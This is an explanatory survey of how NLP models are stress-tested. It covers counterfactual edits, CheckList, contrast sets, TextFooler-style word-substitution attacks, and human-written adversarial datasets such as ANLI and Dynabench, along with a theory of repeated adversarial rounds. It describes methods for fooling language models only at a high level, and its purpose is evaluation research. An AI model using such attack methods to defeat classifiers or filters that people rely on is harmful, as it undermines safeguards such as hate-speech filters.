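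In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had people rather than a program write the new examples. They paid crowdworkers to edit film reviews so that a negative review became positive, or the reverse, without unnecessary changes. An edit might change 3 stars out of 10 to 8 and leave the plot summary alone. When the original and edited reviews are combined, a horror film has both a positive and a negative review, so the word "horror" no longer predicts the label. The workers edited 2,440 reviews, as well as premises and hypotheses from SNLI, at a total cost of $10,778.14.

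On the reviews, an LSTM had these accuracies:

| Training data | Original reviews | Edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Edited | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The network that learned only from edited reviews did badly on the originals, so the edits introduced clues of their own. Training on original and edited reviews together gave the best results on both. BERT was less affected on film reviews but lost more than 30 points on SNLI pairs with an edited premise. A hypothesis-only model trained on the combined SNLI data did barely better than guessing.

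The method's effectiveness depends on how varied the edits are. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyzes a case where several features determine the right answer but the editors change only a few. This can easily happen when workers rely on simple patterns to save time. A model trained on these edits can learn to depend on the few edited features and neglect others that matter as much.

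### CheckList

A product team usually has many possible faults to worry about. CheckList, a method and software tool from Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, helps a team work through them systematically. It borrows from software testing, where engineers check a program's inputs and outputs without looking at its code. The team lists the skills that a task requires, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and writes up to three types of test for each. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon and on two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. These are some of the results:

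| Type of test | Example | Expected result | Failure rates of the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: simple items with known answers | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Positive or neutral | 7.2% to 100% |
| Invariance: a change that should not matter | Replace "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline | Same answer | 6.4% to 20.8% |
| Directional expectation: a change with a known effect | Add "You are lame." to a tweet | Sentiment does not become more positive | 0% to 34.6% |

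Invariance and directional tests compare two answers from the same model, so a team can run them on real messages without labels. For minimum functionality tests, a template with slots for the negation, verb and object can produce many sentences.

The tests revealed differences between models with almost identical scores. BERT and RoBERTa had 91.1% and 91.3% accuracy on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where a model decides whether two questions ask the same thing. One test used pairs of questions that differed only in whether they asked about a person's life before or after becoming an agent. BERT classified every pair as duplicates, while RoBERTa made no mistakes.

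Failure rates like these do not show how often users would notice the problem. If one tweet in 200 contains a negation of the kind in the table, a model that fails on all of them loses only half a percentage point of accuracy on tweets. The test design can also contribute to a failure. BERT and RoBERTa failed on over 95% of sentences such as "This aircraft is not private", which should be neutral. But their training data had only positive and negative labels, and the researchers counted an answer as neutral when the model was unsure whether the sentence was positive or negative.

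CheckList is more useful for finding faults than for ranking models. In one user study, the team behind a commercial sentiment model used CheckList to find new faults in it, although they had already tested it extensively. In another, language specialists with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many faults.

### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that the makers of a dataset build a contrast set by slightly changing items from its test set, usually so that the right answer changes. Each edited item keeps most of the original's wording and therefore most of its misleading clues. The editors don't consult a model while they write, because the items could then reflect that model's particular weaknesses.

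The main measure is consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original. One set comes from NLVR2, a task in which a model decides whether a caption is true of a pair of images. The original caption correctly describes two chow dogs of similar color and pose, face to face in one image. Each of three edits makes it false by changing the dogs to cats, "two" to "three", or similar colors to different ones.

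Suppose a model always answers "false". It gets the three edited captions right and the original wrong, so its accuracy is 3/4 = 75%. But it has not answered the whole set correctly, so its consistency is 0%. Over 100 sets of this form, with 400 items, the same accuracy could go with very different levels of consistency:

| How the errors fall | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| One error in every set | 75% | 0% |
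| Errors independent of each other | 75% | about 32% (0.75⁴) |
| All errors in 25 of the sets | 75% | 75% |

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 items needed 17 to 50 hours of work. They then tested a strong model of the time on each dataset. Some of their results, in accuracy or F1, were:

| Dataset | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
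|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0% |
| DROP (questions that need arithmetic) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |
| NLVR2 (captions) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1% |

Consistency is low partly because scoring is all-or-nothing. NLVR2 has about two edited items for each original, so independent errors would give a consistency of about 0.764 × 0.611² = 29%, close to the measured 30.1%. In IMDb, each set has one original and one edited review, with error rates of 6.2% and 15.8%. These add up to 22.0%, almost exactly the share of sets with an error (22.2%), which suggests that the model rarely got both versions wrong. When it failed, it usually gave both the same answer, as if the review had not been edited.

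People found the edited items only slightly harder. On four datasets, researchers who had not written the edits scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items than on the originals. The largest human drop, 6.8 points, was on Quoref, which tests whether a reader can track who is who in a passage. The model dropped 15.1 points on the same dataset. The added difficulty of the edited items therefore explains only part of the models' losses.

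Contrast sets can show that a model fails on some small edits to a test item, but they can't show that it handles all such edits correctly, because nobody can write every possible edit. They also add little coverage of new domains or users, because their items come from the original test set.

### What still challenged larger models

Most of these tests date from the time of BERT, and it was unclear which would still be difficult for stronger models. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) compared them in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*. They reviewed 177 papers on robustness from 2020 to 2022 and collected 101 pairs of training and test sets. They fine-tuned 19 models, ranging from 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on the training sets, usually with three random seeds.

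Fourteen of the pairings with a test set from another source were no longer difficult. In each, at least one model scored over 90% on its own test set and lost no more than 3 points on the other. For example, one model trained on MNLI scored 91.5% on MNLI and 90.2% on SNLI. Gupta and colleagues argue that further research on these pairings is unlikely to reveal much about robustness. Most pairings for paraphrases and for checking claims against evidence remained difficult.

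The results on stress tests were mixed. Among models with at least 85% accuracy or F1 on their original task, the best scores were:

| Test | Best score |
|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9% |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2% |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3% |
| PAWS, Quora part | 50.9% |
| SNLI with counterfactual edits | 82.9% |
| IMDb with counterfactual edits | 94.5% |
| IMDb contrast set, edited items | 95.7% |
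| BoolQ contrast set | 79.3% |

Sentiment models had largely passed these tests, but inference and paraphrase models had not. The shortcut rules that HANS targets give the right answer on half of its items, so a model that always followed them would score 50%. The near-perfect score on lexical overlap therefore shows real progress on that rule. But models trained on Quora questions still did badly on PAWS, which also tests for reliance on word overlap, so success against a shortcut in one task did not carry over to another.

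Training data seem to be part of the cause. A large model trained on WANLI, an inference dataset that people and AI wrote together, did not do substantially worse on any part of HANS than on WANLI's own test set. However, its accuracy on WANLI was only 78.3%, so it had less room to drop.

All 19 models scored above 89% on QQP, but CheckList still exposed gaps. No model scored above 95% on even half of the 53 CheckList tests for QQP, and on seven of those tests none scored above 60%. Larger models generally did better, but the gains leveled off, and on some tests accuracy fell by 10 points from one size to the next. Two newer models with 13 billion parameters did not improve on the best older one.

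Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5-11B, a model trained to follow instructions, on contrast sets, with eight examples per task in the prompt. Its consistency was well below its accuracy on the original items. It was much more consistent than the 2020 models on four datasets, including IMDb, but not on BoolQ or DROP, even though its training had included data for both. Asking it to reason step by step did not raise its consistency on any dataset.

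### Inflated success rates for automated attacks

Gupta and colleagues also examined automated attacks, which edit a text until a model changes its answer. TextFooler, for instance, finds the words that most influence the answer and replaces them with similar ones. Researchers usually report an attack's success rate, which is the share of correctly answered items for which it finds an edit that makes the model wrong. TextFooler's success rate against GPT-2 XL on MNLI was 94.9%.

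The usual measure assumes that the edit leaves the right answer unchanged. Gupta and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the edited versions of 100 items from MNLI and 100 from the news dataset AGNews. For three of the five attacks, about 40% of the edits to MNLI items changed the right answer, so a model that changed its answer may have been correct. One person checked a sample of TextFooler's MNLI edits and judged 35% of them incomprehensible or too ambiguous to label.

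The researchers then counted an attack as successful only if the right answer stayed the same and a separate detector failed to flag the text. TextFooler's success rate against GPT-2 XL fell from 94.9% to 6%. The success rate of DeepWordBug, which misspells words, fell by 51.5 points on MNLI.

Removing edits that change the right answer is clearly justified because they aren't evidence of a weakness, although GPT-4 mislabeled an estimated 10% to 20% of the texts. Discarding edits that the detector catches instead measures how well the model and detector work together, since those edits still fooled the model. TextFooler's 6% is also especially favorable to the defense because the detector was trained on TextFooler's edits. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to avoid it.

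### Results from 2025 and 2026

Gupta and colleagues did not fine-tune models larger than 13 billion parameters or test the leading commercial ones, so their scores are best treated as historical. Later results suggest that some of the same weaknesses persisted in newer models. For example, the largest OLMo2 model that Boglioni and colleagues tested in 2025 still did far worse on HANS and PAWS than on SNLI, though it had received very little fine-tuning.

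Word overlap may also help larger models score well. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models on inference pairs containing metaphors. The models generally did better on datasets where the premise and hypothesis shared more words, and the researchers suggest that this may explain their strong results. The evidence is only a correlation across datasets, and sentences also tended to be longer where overlap was lower, which may have made them harder for other reasons. HANS avoids this problem by keeping overlap high in every item while varying the right answer.

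Researchers have also continued to use contrastive tests for translation. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models choose the translation that fits a word's context. Compared with a basic prompt, asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 86% to 96% on the validation items, but only from 94% to 96% on the test items. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these scores do not describe the leading models of late 2026.

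HANS, PAWS and the first contrast sets have been public since 2019 or 2020, so newer models may have seen them in training, and high scores would be hard to interpret. A new set of edits to private items would be a better test of whether the old faults remain.

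## Datasets written by people to fool a model

In adversarial data collection, people write items until a model gets them wrong. This can reveal faults that no researcher had listed, whereas a stress test can only find faults that somebody already suspected. The method has produced hard tests and useful training data. However, a test made from one model's mistakes is a poor basis for comparing that model with others, and it doesn't show how often those mistakes occur in use.

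### How ANLI's writers worked

The best-known dataset of this kind is Adversarial NLI (ANLI), which Nie, Williams and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial NLI* (2019). Each round of writing had five steps:

1. A writer received a short passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a hypothesis to match.
2. The model labeled the hypothesis, and the writer saw the probability it gave to each label.
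3. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later ones. If it was wrong, the writer explained what might have misled it.
4. Two other people checked the label, and a third broke ties. The team discarded items that remained in dispute.
5. The team trained a stronger model, adding the new items to its training data, and began the next round with new passages.

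Writers earned a bonus for each confirmed error. In one item, a goose runs onto the field during a rugby match and the crowd chants its name. The hypothesis, that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, follows from the passage, but the model labeled it neutral. The writer suspected that the word "believed" had made the statement look uncertain.

| Round | Model in the loop | Passages | Training items | Test items | Confirmed error rate |
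|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 1,000 | 18.3% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 1,000 | 8.1% |
| 3 | RoBERTa, retrained | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others | 100,459 | 1,200 | 8.6% |

The training sets include items that the model answered correctly, but the test sets contain only confirmed errors. In rounds 2 and 3, a program picked one of several copies of RoBERTa for each attempt, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. The models became harder to fool. The average time to get a confirmed error rose from 199 seconds in round 1 to 355 in round 2, and the error rate on Wikipedia passages fell to 6.9% in round 3. The writers also changed their methods. Items that required reasoning about numbers made up 38% of a sample from round 1 but less than 20% in round 3, while the share that depended on word meanings more than doubled.

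### ANLI scores

The three labels are equally common in ANLI's test sets, so guessing gives 33%. Some of the accuracies that Nie and colleagues reported were:

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 86.7% |
| BERT | The same plus all of ANLI and FEVER | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 86.0% |
| XLNet | The same plus all of ANLI and FEVER | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 89.6% |
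| RoBERTa | The same plus all of ANLI and FEVER | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |

FEVER is a fact-checking dataset converted to the inference format. BERT scored zero on the round 1 test because the test contains only items that this copy of BERT got wrong. Training on ANLI greatly improved the scores on all three rounds and left MNLI accuracy almost unchanged.

Not all of the gains reflect better reasoning about the passages. A version of RoBERTa that saw only the hypotheses scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, barely below the full model. Nie and colleagues conclude that these rounds were too hard for the models to benefit from the passage. The scores also show that ANLI's writers, like SNLI's, left some clues in their wording. On separate stress tests, adding ANLI to RoBERTa's training data raised accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62% to 81%, but barely changed accuracy on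 negation or word overlap.

Larger models did little better at first. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues noted in *Dynabench* (2021) that GPT-3 scored barely above chance on ANLI with a few examples in its prompt. Boglioni and colleagues found in 2025 that OLMo2 32B still did much worse on ANLI than on SNLI. ANLI has since become an ordinary fixed test. For example, *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (2026) uses ANLI's second round to evaluate small models.

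Recent comparisons of commercial models use measures other than ANLI. In *aiXamine* (2026), Gemini 3 averaged 77.2 and GPT-5 averaged 71.6 over ten tests of adversarial robustness. These averages can't be converted into ANLI scores, and Google and OpenAI have since released newer models. As with HANS and PAWS, ANLI's items may also be in newer models' training data.

### Dynabench

Dynabench, which Kiela and colleagues launched as a web platform, extended ANLI's method to several tasks. Their idea was to measure a model by how often people could fool it, and to use the resulting items to train the next model. The first four tasks had these totals in 2021:

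| Task | Rounds | Items | Confirmed model errors, as a share of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

The shares cannot be compared between tasks, because the models and the writers' instructions differed. The hate speech task offers better evidence of progress, because the team also tested its models on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests. The model from the last round scored 94% on HateCheck, higher than any model HateCheck's makers had tested.

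People who are paid to fool a model may write things that ordinary users would not, a risk that Kiela and colleagues acknowledge. In the sentiment task, they gave some writers a sentence from a real review and asked them to edit it until the model failed. The edited sentences were more varied than those written from scratch. Kiela and colleagues also recommend mixing adversarial items with ordinary ones, preferably collected from natural sources, for both training and testing.

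Kiela and colleagues answer two other objections. A benchmark that keeps changing makes scores from different years hard to compare, but yearly machine translation contests already have this problem, and researchers tolerate it. To check that new models haven't lost old skills, developers can test them on every past round. Adversarial items also cost more, at about $1.00 each for ANLI, compared with $0.50 for validated SNLI items and $0.64 for MNLI. They hoped the tests would stay useful for longer, which would justify the extra cost.

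Much of the data from these rounds has since been added to fixed collections. BOSS, for example, includes the platform's early sentiment and question-answering data under the names DynaSent and AdversarialQA. Fixed collections make it easy to compare models, but their items are no longer adapted to the models being tested.

### Adversarial filtering

Adversarial filtering automates part of this process. A program finds the items that a chosen model can answer easily and removes or replaces them. *SWAG* (2018), a multiple-choice test about what happens next in a video, used the method before ANLI. A language model wrote the wrong answers, and machine-written text often has a recognizable style. *SWAG* therefore trained classifiers on features such as sentence length and word choice, which shouldn't reveal what happens next. It repeatedly replaced wrong answers that the classifiers could detect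 until the classifiers' accuracy fell from 60% to near chance. *HellaSwag* (2019) repeated the procedure with stronger models to write and detect wrong answers.

This method needs a large supply of spare wrong answers and a newly trained classifier at every step. *WinoGrande* (2019), a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, introduced a cheaper algorithm called AFLite that works on a finished dataset:

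1. Train a model on a small part of the data, then use it to turn each remaining item into a vector.
2. Split the vectors at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the rest.
3. For each item, calculate the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the items with the highest shares, provided they exceed a threshold, and repeat until few items qualify.

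If 18 of 20 classifiers predict an item's label correctly, the share of correct predictions is 0.9, which makes the item a candidate for removal by AFLite at a threshold of 0.75. WinoGrande's makers trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of their 53,000 items, discarded those, and filtered the other 47,000. AFLite doesn't need anyone to name a shortcut in advance, and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) reports that it removes items with previously unknown shortcuts. But it can't separate items that are easy because of a shortcut from items that are easy because the model has the skill. It also can't produce new kinds of questions, as a human writer can.

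### Stronger models in the loop

A dataset aimed at one model might lose its value when a better model arrives. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Beat the AI* by collecting question-answering data against three models in turn, with 12,000 questions about SQuAD passages for each model. The three sets together form AdversarialQA. The team then trained new copies of RoBERTa on 10,000 questions from each set, and on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions for comparison.

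| Model that writers tried to fool | Writers' success rate | Human F1 on the questions | F1 of RoBERTa trained on them: SQuAD test | F1 of RoBERTa trained on them: questions that fooled RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SQuAD) | – | – | 82.8 | 22.1 |
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 78.5 | 80.0 | 39.9 |
| BERT | 47.1% | 76.9 | 75.1 | 38.8 |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 73.7 | 72.1 | 41.0 |

Training on questions written to fool BiDAF, by far the weakest of the three models, helped RoBERTa almost as much on the hardest test as training on questions written against RoBERTa itself, so the data stayed useful for training after BiDAF had become outdated. Their usefulness as a test didn't last as long. RoBERTa, trained on SQuAD and all the adversarial data, scored 74.1 on the BiDAF questions, close to the human score of 78.5.

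Training on questions that had fooled stronger models made RoBERTa worse at ordinary SQuAD questions. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that people had to write more unusual questions to fool a stronger model. RoBERTa's SQuAD score did not drop when the researchers added the adversarial questions to the full SQuAD training set instead of using them alone. It scored 86.5 on SQuAD, about the same as without them, and its score on the questions that had fooled it rose from 26.7 to 45.9.

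The questions also became harder for people. Even after the team removed questions that none of three extra readers could answer, human F1 was almost 5 points lower on the RoBERTa set than on the BiDAF set. A low model score on these tests therefore partly reflects questions that people also find difficult or unclear.

### Adversarial and ordinary questions compared

Writers who try to fool a model may differ in skill from those who don't, or may receive different passages. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) avoided this by randomly assigning workers to three groups and giving each group the same 10,000 passages. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model present. Each passage was the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and each group wrote five questions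 per passage. Workers earned $0.75 for five questions, plus $0.15 for each one that fooled the model. The study involved 984 workers and cost about $50,000.

The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, with the same number of questions per passage. For the first, they took only the questions that had fooled BERT. For the second, they drew at random from everything the same group had written, whether or not it had fooled BERT. The third came from the group without a model. RoBERTa, trained on each set, gave this share of exactly correct answers:

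| Test set | Questions that fooled BERT | Random adversarial questions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA, RoBERTa part | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 35.6% | 40.4% | 41.3% |

Adversarial training data helped on the first two test sets, whose makers had also used a model in the loop, and hurt on the others. When the researchers trained BERT instead, ordinary questions gave significantly better results than adversarial ones on 9 of 12 outside datasets. This is strong evidence that one round of adversarial writing doesn't make a model robust in general. Two of the researchers, Kaushik and Kiela, also worked on Dynabench, so they weren't outside critics.

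Training on randomly chosen adversarial questions gave better results on nearly all the outside datasets than training on only the successful ones, so a team that collects adversarial data for training should probably keep the failed attempts. Adding 23,100 ordinary questions from an earlier dataset to each training set also reduced the disadvantage of adversarial data.

### Twenty rounds instead of one

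Kaushik and colleagues never updated the model while people were writing items. If a model learns from each round, writers have to look for new weaknesses, and their items might cover more of the task over time. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds to test this in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. To make this feasible, they used only ten paragraphs from old books as premises. Workers wrote 550 hypotheses per round under each of three conditions: no model, a fixed model, and a model retrained after every round.

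The researchers and five other specialists wrote a separate test of about 1,000 items on the same paragraphs without a model in the loop, which makes it a much fairer test than one built from a model's errors. After 20 rounds, training on data from the retrained-model condition gave 84.4% accuracy. That was 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary data, which works out to about 79% accuracy for the ordinary data. Training on data from the fixed-model condition gave an accuracy between the two. Individual human answers were 93.2% accurate.

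Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, then stopped helping much. This early lead may explain why Kaushik and colleagues found no general benefit from a single round of adversarial collection. Adversarial items cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues consider them the better purchase in the long run because the value of ordinary items levels off.

The adversarial items were also more varied and had fewer familiar shortcuts. A model given only the hypothesis labeled 75.4% of the ordinary items correctly, but only 69.7% of those from the retrained-model condition. The benefit extended to ALBERT, a model that had not been used to collect the items, which scored 85.8% with these items and 83.1% with ordinary ones.

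However, none of the three kinds of data improved accuracy on HANS or on MNLI's test of unfamiliar genres. The models had improved on new questions about the same ten paragraphs used in training, with about 700 training items for each paragraph. This result supports using adversarial rounds to cover a known domain, but it doesn't show that they protect against a shift to another one. A mathematical analysis of such rounds also proves that progress can stall over further rounds.

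### The bias against the model in the loop

These experiments mainly concern training. When researchers use adversarial items as a test, the way they select the items affects the scores. Suppose models A and B each answer 80% of 1,000 ordinary items correctly, and half of their errors are on the same items. Model C is worse overall, at 70%, but shares only 20 of its errors with A. If a benchmark keeps the 200 items that A got wrong, the scores become:

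| Model | All 1,000 items | The 200 items that A got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% |
| B | 80% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 90% |

A comes last because the benchmark keeps only items that A got wrong, although A is as good as B. C comes first because its mistakes differ from A's, so the benchmark has discarded nearly all the items on which C fails.

ANLI shows the same effect. After training on round 1, RoBERTa scored well above BERT on that round (68.7% to 44.2%) and on MNLI. But on round 2, where writers tried to fool RoBERTa, it scored 19.3% while BERT scored 32.6%.

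Some of the selected errors are specific to a single training run. Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data with different random seeds and tested the new copies on questions the original had failed. The new copies gave exactly the right answer to 19.7% of them. The original's score of zero therefore exaggerates how hard these questions are, even for the same type of model.

### What filtering does to rankings and labels

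*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured this bias with 18 models and four datasets. The study filtered each test set with AFLite, using each model in turn to identify the easy items, then scored all 18 models on the rest.

Filtering with stronger models made the tests much harder. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI validation set, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking also depended on which model did the filtering. A model usually fell several places, and never rose, when a model of its own type filtered the items.

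Some of this instability is unavoidable, because a few items can change the ranking when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, close to guessing. But random noise would sometimes move a model up, so it doesn't explain why models did worse specifically on tests filtered using models of their own type.

The filtered tests also contained more items with disputed labels. Five people had labeled each MNLI and SNLI validation item, and they agreed less on the items that remained as the filter got stronger. Some of these items may be truly difficult, while others are ambiguous or mislabeled. A model that answers a mislabeled item correctly is marked wrong.

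There is less evidence on datasets written by people. Phang and colleagues trained models on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on ANLI. RoBERTa scored well below chance on the two rounds written against it, while most other models scored at about chance. Phang and colleagues found similar signs in AdversarialQA. But only two of their models had served as targets for human writers, and stronger models still generally did better than weaker ones on these tests. The severe reordering of models they saw with AFLite may not occur when people write the items and others check them.

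### Average and worst cases

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that fooling current models is neither necessary nor sufficient for an item to belong in a good benchmark. Their first concern, which model C illustrates, is that a developer can lead a benchmark of items that fooled a target model with a model that differs from the target but is no better. For example, the developer could avoid the target's pretraining data so that the new model makes different mistakes.

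They also point out that selection can remove whole skills from a test if the target model already has them. For example, in equal-sized samples of the questions that Kaushik and colleagues collected, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so few of these questions fooled it. A later model that was bad at dates would therefore lose few points on this test.

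Bowman and Dahl would rather repair fixed i.i.d. tests. They want items that cover the full range of the task, more reliable labels, measures that expose social bias, and enough items to detect small improvements. The number of items needed grows as models improve. A few thousand can usually distinguish 80% accuracy from 81%, but distinguishing 98% from 98.1%, which is the same relative reduction in errors, takes about 100 times as many. Adversarial selection is attractive because it keeps the test from consisting mostly of items that every model gets right.

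The rate at which writers fool a model doesn't show how often the model will fail for ordinary users. In ANLI's second round, about one attempt in 12 produced a confirmed error, but these attempts came from people who were paid to find errors and could see the model's probabilities. Ordinary users might run into a weakness that these writers found quickly every day, or it might almost never matter to them. The rate also changes with the bonus, the instructions and the writers' experience, so using it to compare models is fair only if those stay the same.

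Kiela and colleagues consider the average case less interesting than the worst case, particularly for systems people depend on. A hate speech filter, for example, will face users who try to get around it, and its average accuracy on ordinary posts is a poor guide to how well it will handle them. The researchers still recommend evaluating models on good fixed test sets as well as on all adversarial rounds, to show both kinds of performance. They also suggest using several different models in the loop, which would reduce the bias against any one of them but could not represent models that don't exist yet.

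Bowman and Dahl would also allow adversarial testing in occasional competitions. Writers would attack each system separately, and the organizers would compare how hard it was to find valid errors in each. This avoids unfairly testing every model on one model's mistakes. For routine comparisons, they would keep a conventional benchmark. In practice, the two sides therefore disagree less than their criticisms suggest, and mainly about which kind of test should guide everyday research.

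### Models as writers

Language models can now write some of the attacks. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) describes a model that learns to imitate human attacks from an early round and generates more of them to retrain a classifier. The researchers then test the classifier on attacks that people wrote in later rounds of ANLI and of Dynabench's hate speech task. This is a sensible check because a classifier could easily learn to resist machine-written attacks without becoming harder for people to fool.

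*VAULT* (2025) automates both writing and checking. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, writes hypotheses to fool a small version of RoBERTa trained on SNLI. Three other language models then check the labels, and an item passes only if all three agree. This is much cheaper than paying writers and verifiers, so a team could run many more rounds. But if the three checkers make the same mistake, they can approve a wrong label. They will also tend to reject items that are difficult for them. The remaining items may be hard for RoBERTa but easy for larger models, so they are better suited to training the small model than to comparing large ones.

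## A mathematical model of repeated adversarial rounds

Human writers are expensive, so few teams have run more than three or four adversarial rounds. An experiment on one task also can't show what further rounds would do on others. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) studied the question mathematically in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*. They proved that three rounds can greatly reduce errors on a fixed target, but that further rounds, however many, are not guaranteed to keep pushing the error towards zero.

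### The rules of the game

The theory covers tasks with two possible answers. It assumes a target distribution, which contains all the inputs that matter, and starting data that may represent the target imperfectly. Each round has three steps:

1. Developers fit a model to the current data. It gets at most a share ε of those data wrong.
2. Annotators find everything in the target distribution that the model gets wrong, and supply the right answers.
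3. The organizers mix the starting data with the mistakes of every model so far, in equal parts. This mixture is the data for the next round.

At the end, a majority vote of all the models determines the answer for each input. Developers have reason to want an error well below ε, because a model that gets only 5% of the target wrong may fail on the inputs that matter most in use.

### Why perfect fitting gives a perfect vote

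Suppose that ε is zero, so every model fits its data perfectly. The first model can still be wrong about inputs that the starting data left out. Annotators add those mistakes to the data, so the second model gets them all right, though it may make new mistakes elsewhere. Annotators add these too, and the third model gets right everything that either of the others missed. No two models share a mistake:

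| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the starting data | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Missed by model 1 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Missed by model 2 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Missed by model 3 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |

A vote of three models fails only if at least two of them are wrong, so this one never fails.

### The bound for three rounds

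Let ε be 5%, and suppose the starting data match the target. The first model gets at most 5% of the target wrong. The second model's data are half starting data and half mistakes of the first model. If it got more than 10% of either half wrong, its error on the whole would exceed 5%. It therefore gets at most 10% of the target wrong and repeats at most 10% of the first model's mistakes. The third model's data have three equal parts, so both limits rise to 15%.

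These limits restrict how often two models can be wrong together:

- Models 1 and 2: at most 5% × 10% = 0.5% of the target
- Models 1 and 3: at most 5% × 15% = 0.75%
- Models 2 and 3: at most 10% × 15% = 1.5%

The vote's error is at most the sum, 2.75%. For any ε, the same steps give a bound of 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε², which is "of order ε²". Ignoring the constant 11 would suggest that three rounds reduce the error from 5% to 0.25%, but the guaranteed reduction is slightly less than half. The guaranteed reduction is much larger for models that fit well, with a bound of 0.11% at ε = 1%. When ε is above about 9%, the bound is no better than the one for a single model.

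If the starting data differ from the target, the bound grows by 8ε times ½ d, where d is Ben-David's distance between the two. If ½ d is 5 percentage points, the vote's error is at most 4.75%, while the first model alone could be wrong on 10% of the target.

### Why progress can stall

Shirali and colleagues also proved that the vote's error can stay at ε²/8 or above, no matter how many rounds follow or how the organizers weight the data and the votes. Their proof constructs a sequence of models that satisfy all the rules but share a small set of mistakes.

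With ε = 5%, each model in this sequence gets 1.25% of the target wrong. The core accounts for about 0.03% of the target, and the rest of each model's mistakes are its own. Annotators report the core in every round, but it makes up only 2.5% of each batch of mistakes. A model may get 5% of its data wrong, so the next model can miss the core again. The vote can't correct the mistakes in the core because every model makes them.

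After 40 rounds, the construction starts to reuse old models. By then, at least one old batch of mistakes has so little weight in the data that a new model can repeat all of them and stay within the 5% limit. The starting data also lose weight. In an equal mixture, they make up one twentieth of the total in round 20, so a model could fail on every starting item that no earlier model had missed and still have an overall error of at most 5%.

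Machine learning researchers call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) describes it occurring in practice when developers retrain a model only on its failures, and reports that mixing in a moderate amount of original data substantially improves performance. But mixing in original data doesn't remove the core in the proof, which remains for any choice of weights.

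In the theory, 0.03% and 2.75% are the same order of error, because both are fixed multiples of ε². But the larger is 88 times the smaller, so rounds after the third might still be worth running. The theorem only rules out a general guarantee that more rounds will bring the error below order ε².

### How wrong labels accumulate

So far, every item has had a correct label. Suppose instead that 10% of the target has random labels, perhaps because annotators disagree about those items. Any model will be wrong on about half of them, or 5% of the target. If it also makes real mistakes on another 5%, half of the errors that annotators return will come from randomly labeled items. The next round's data combine these errors with an equal amount of starting data, so the share of randomly labeled items rises from 10% to 30%.

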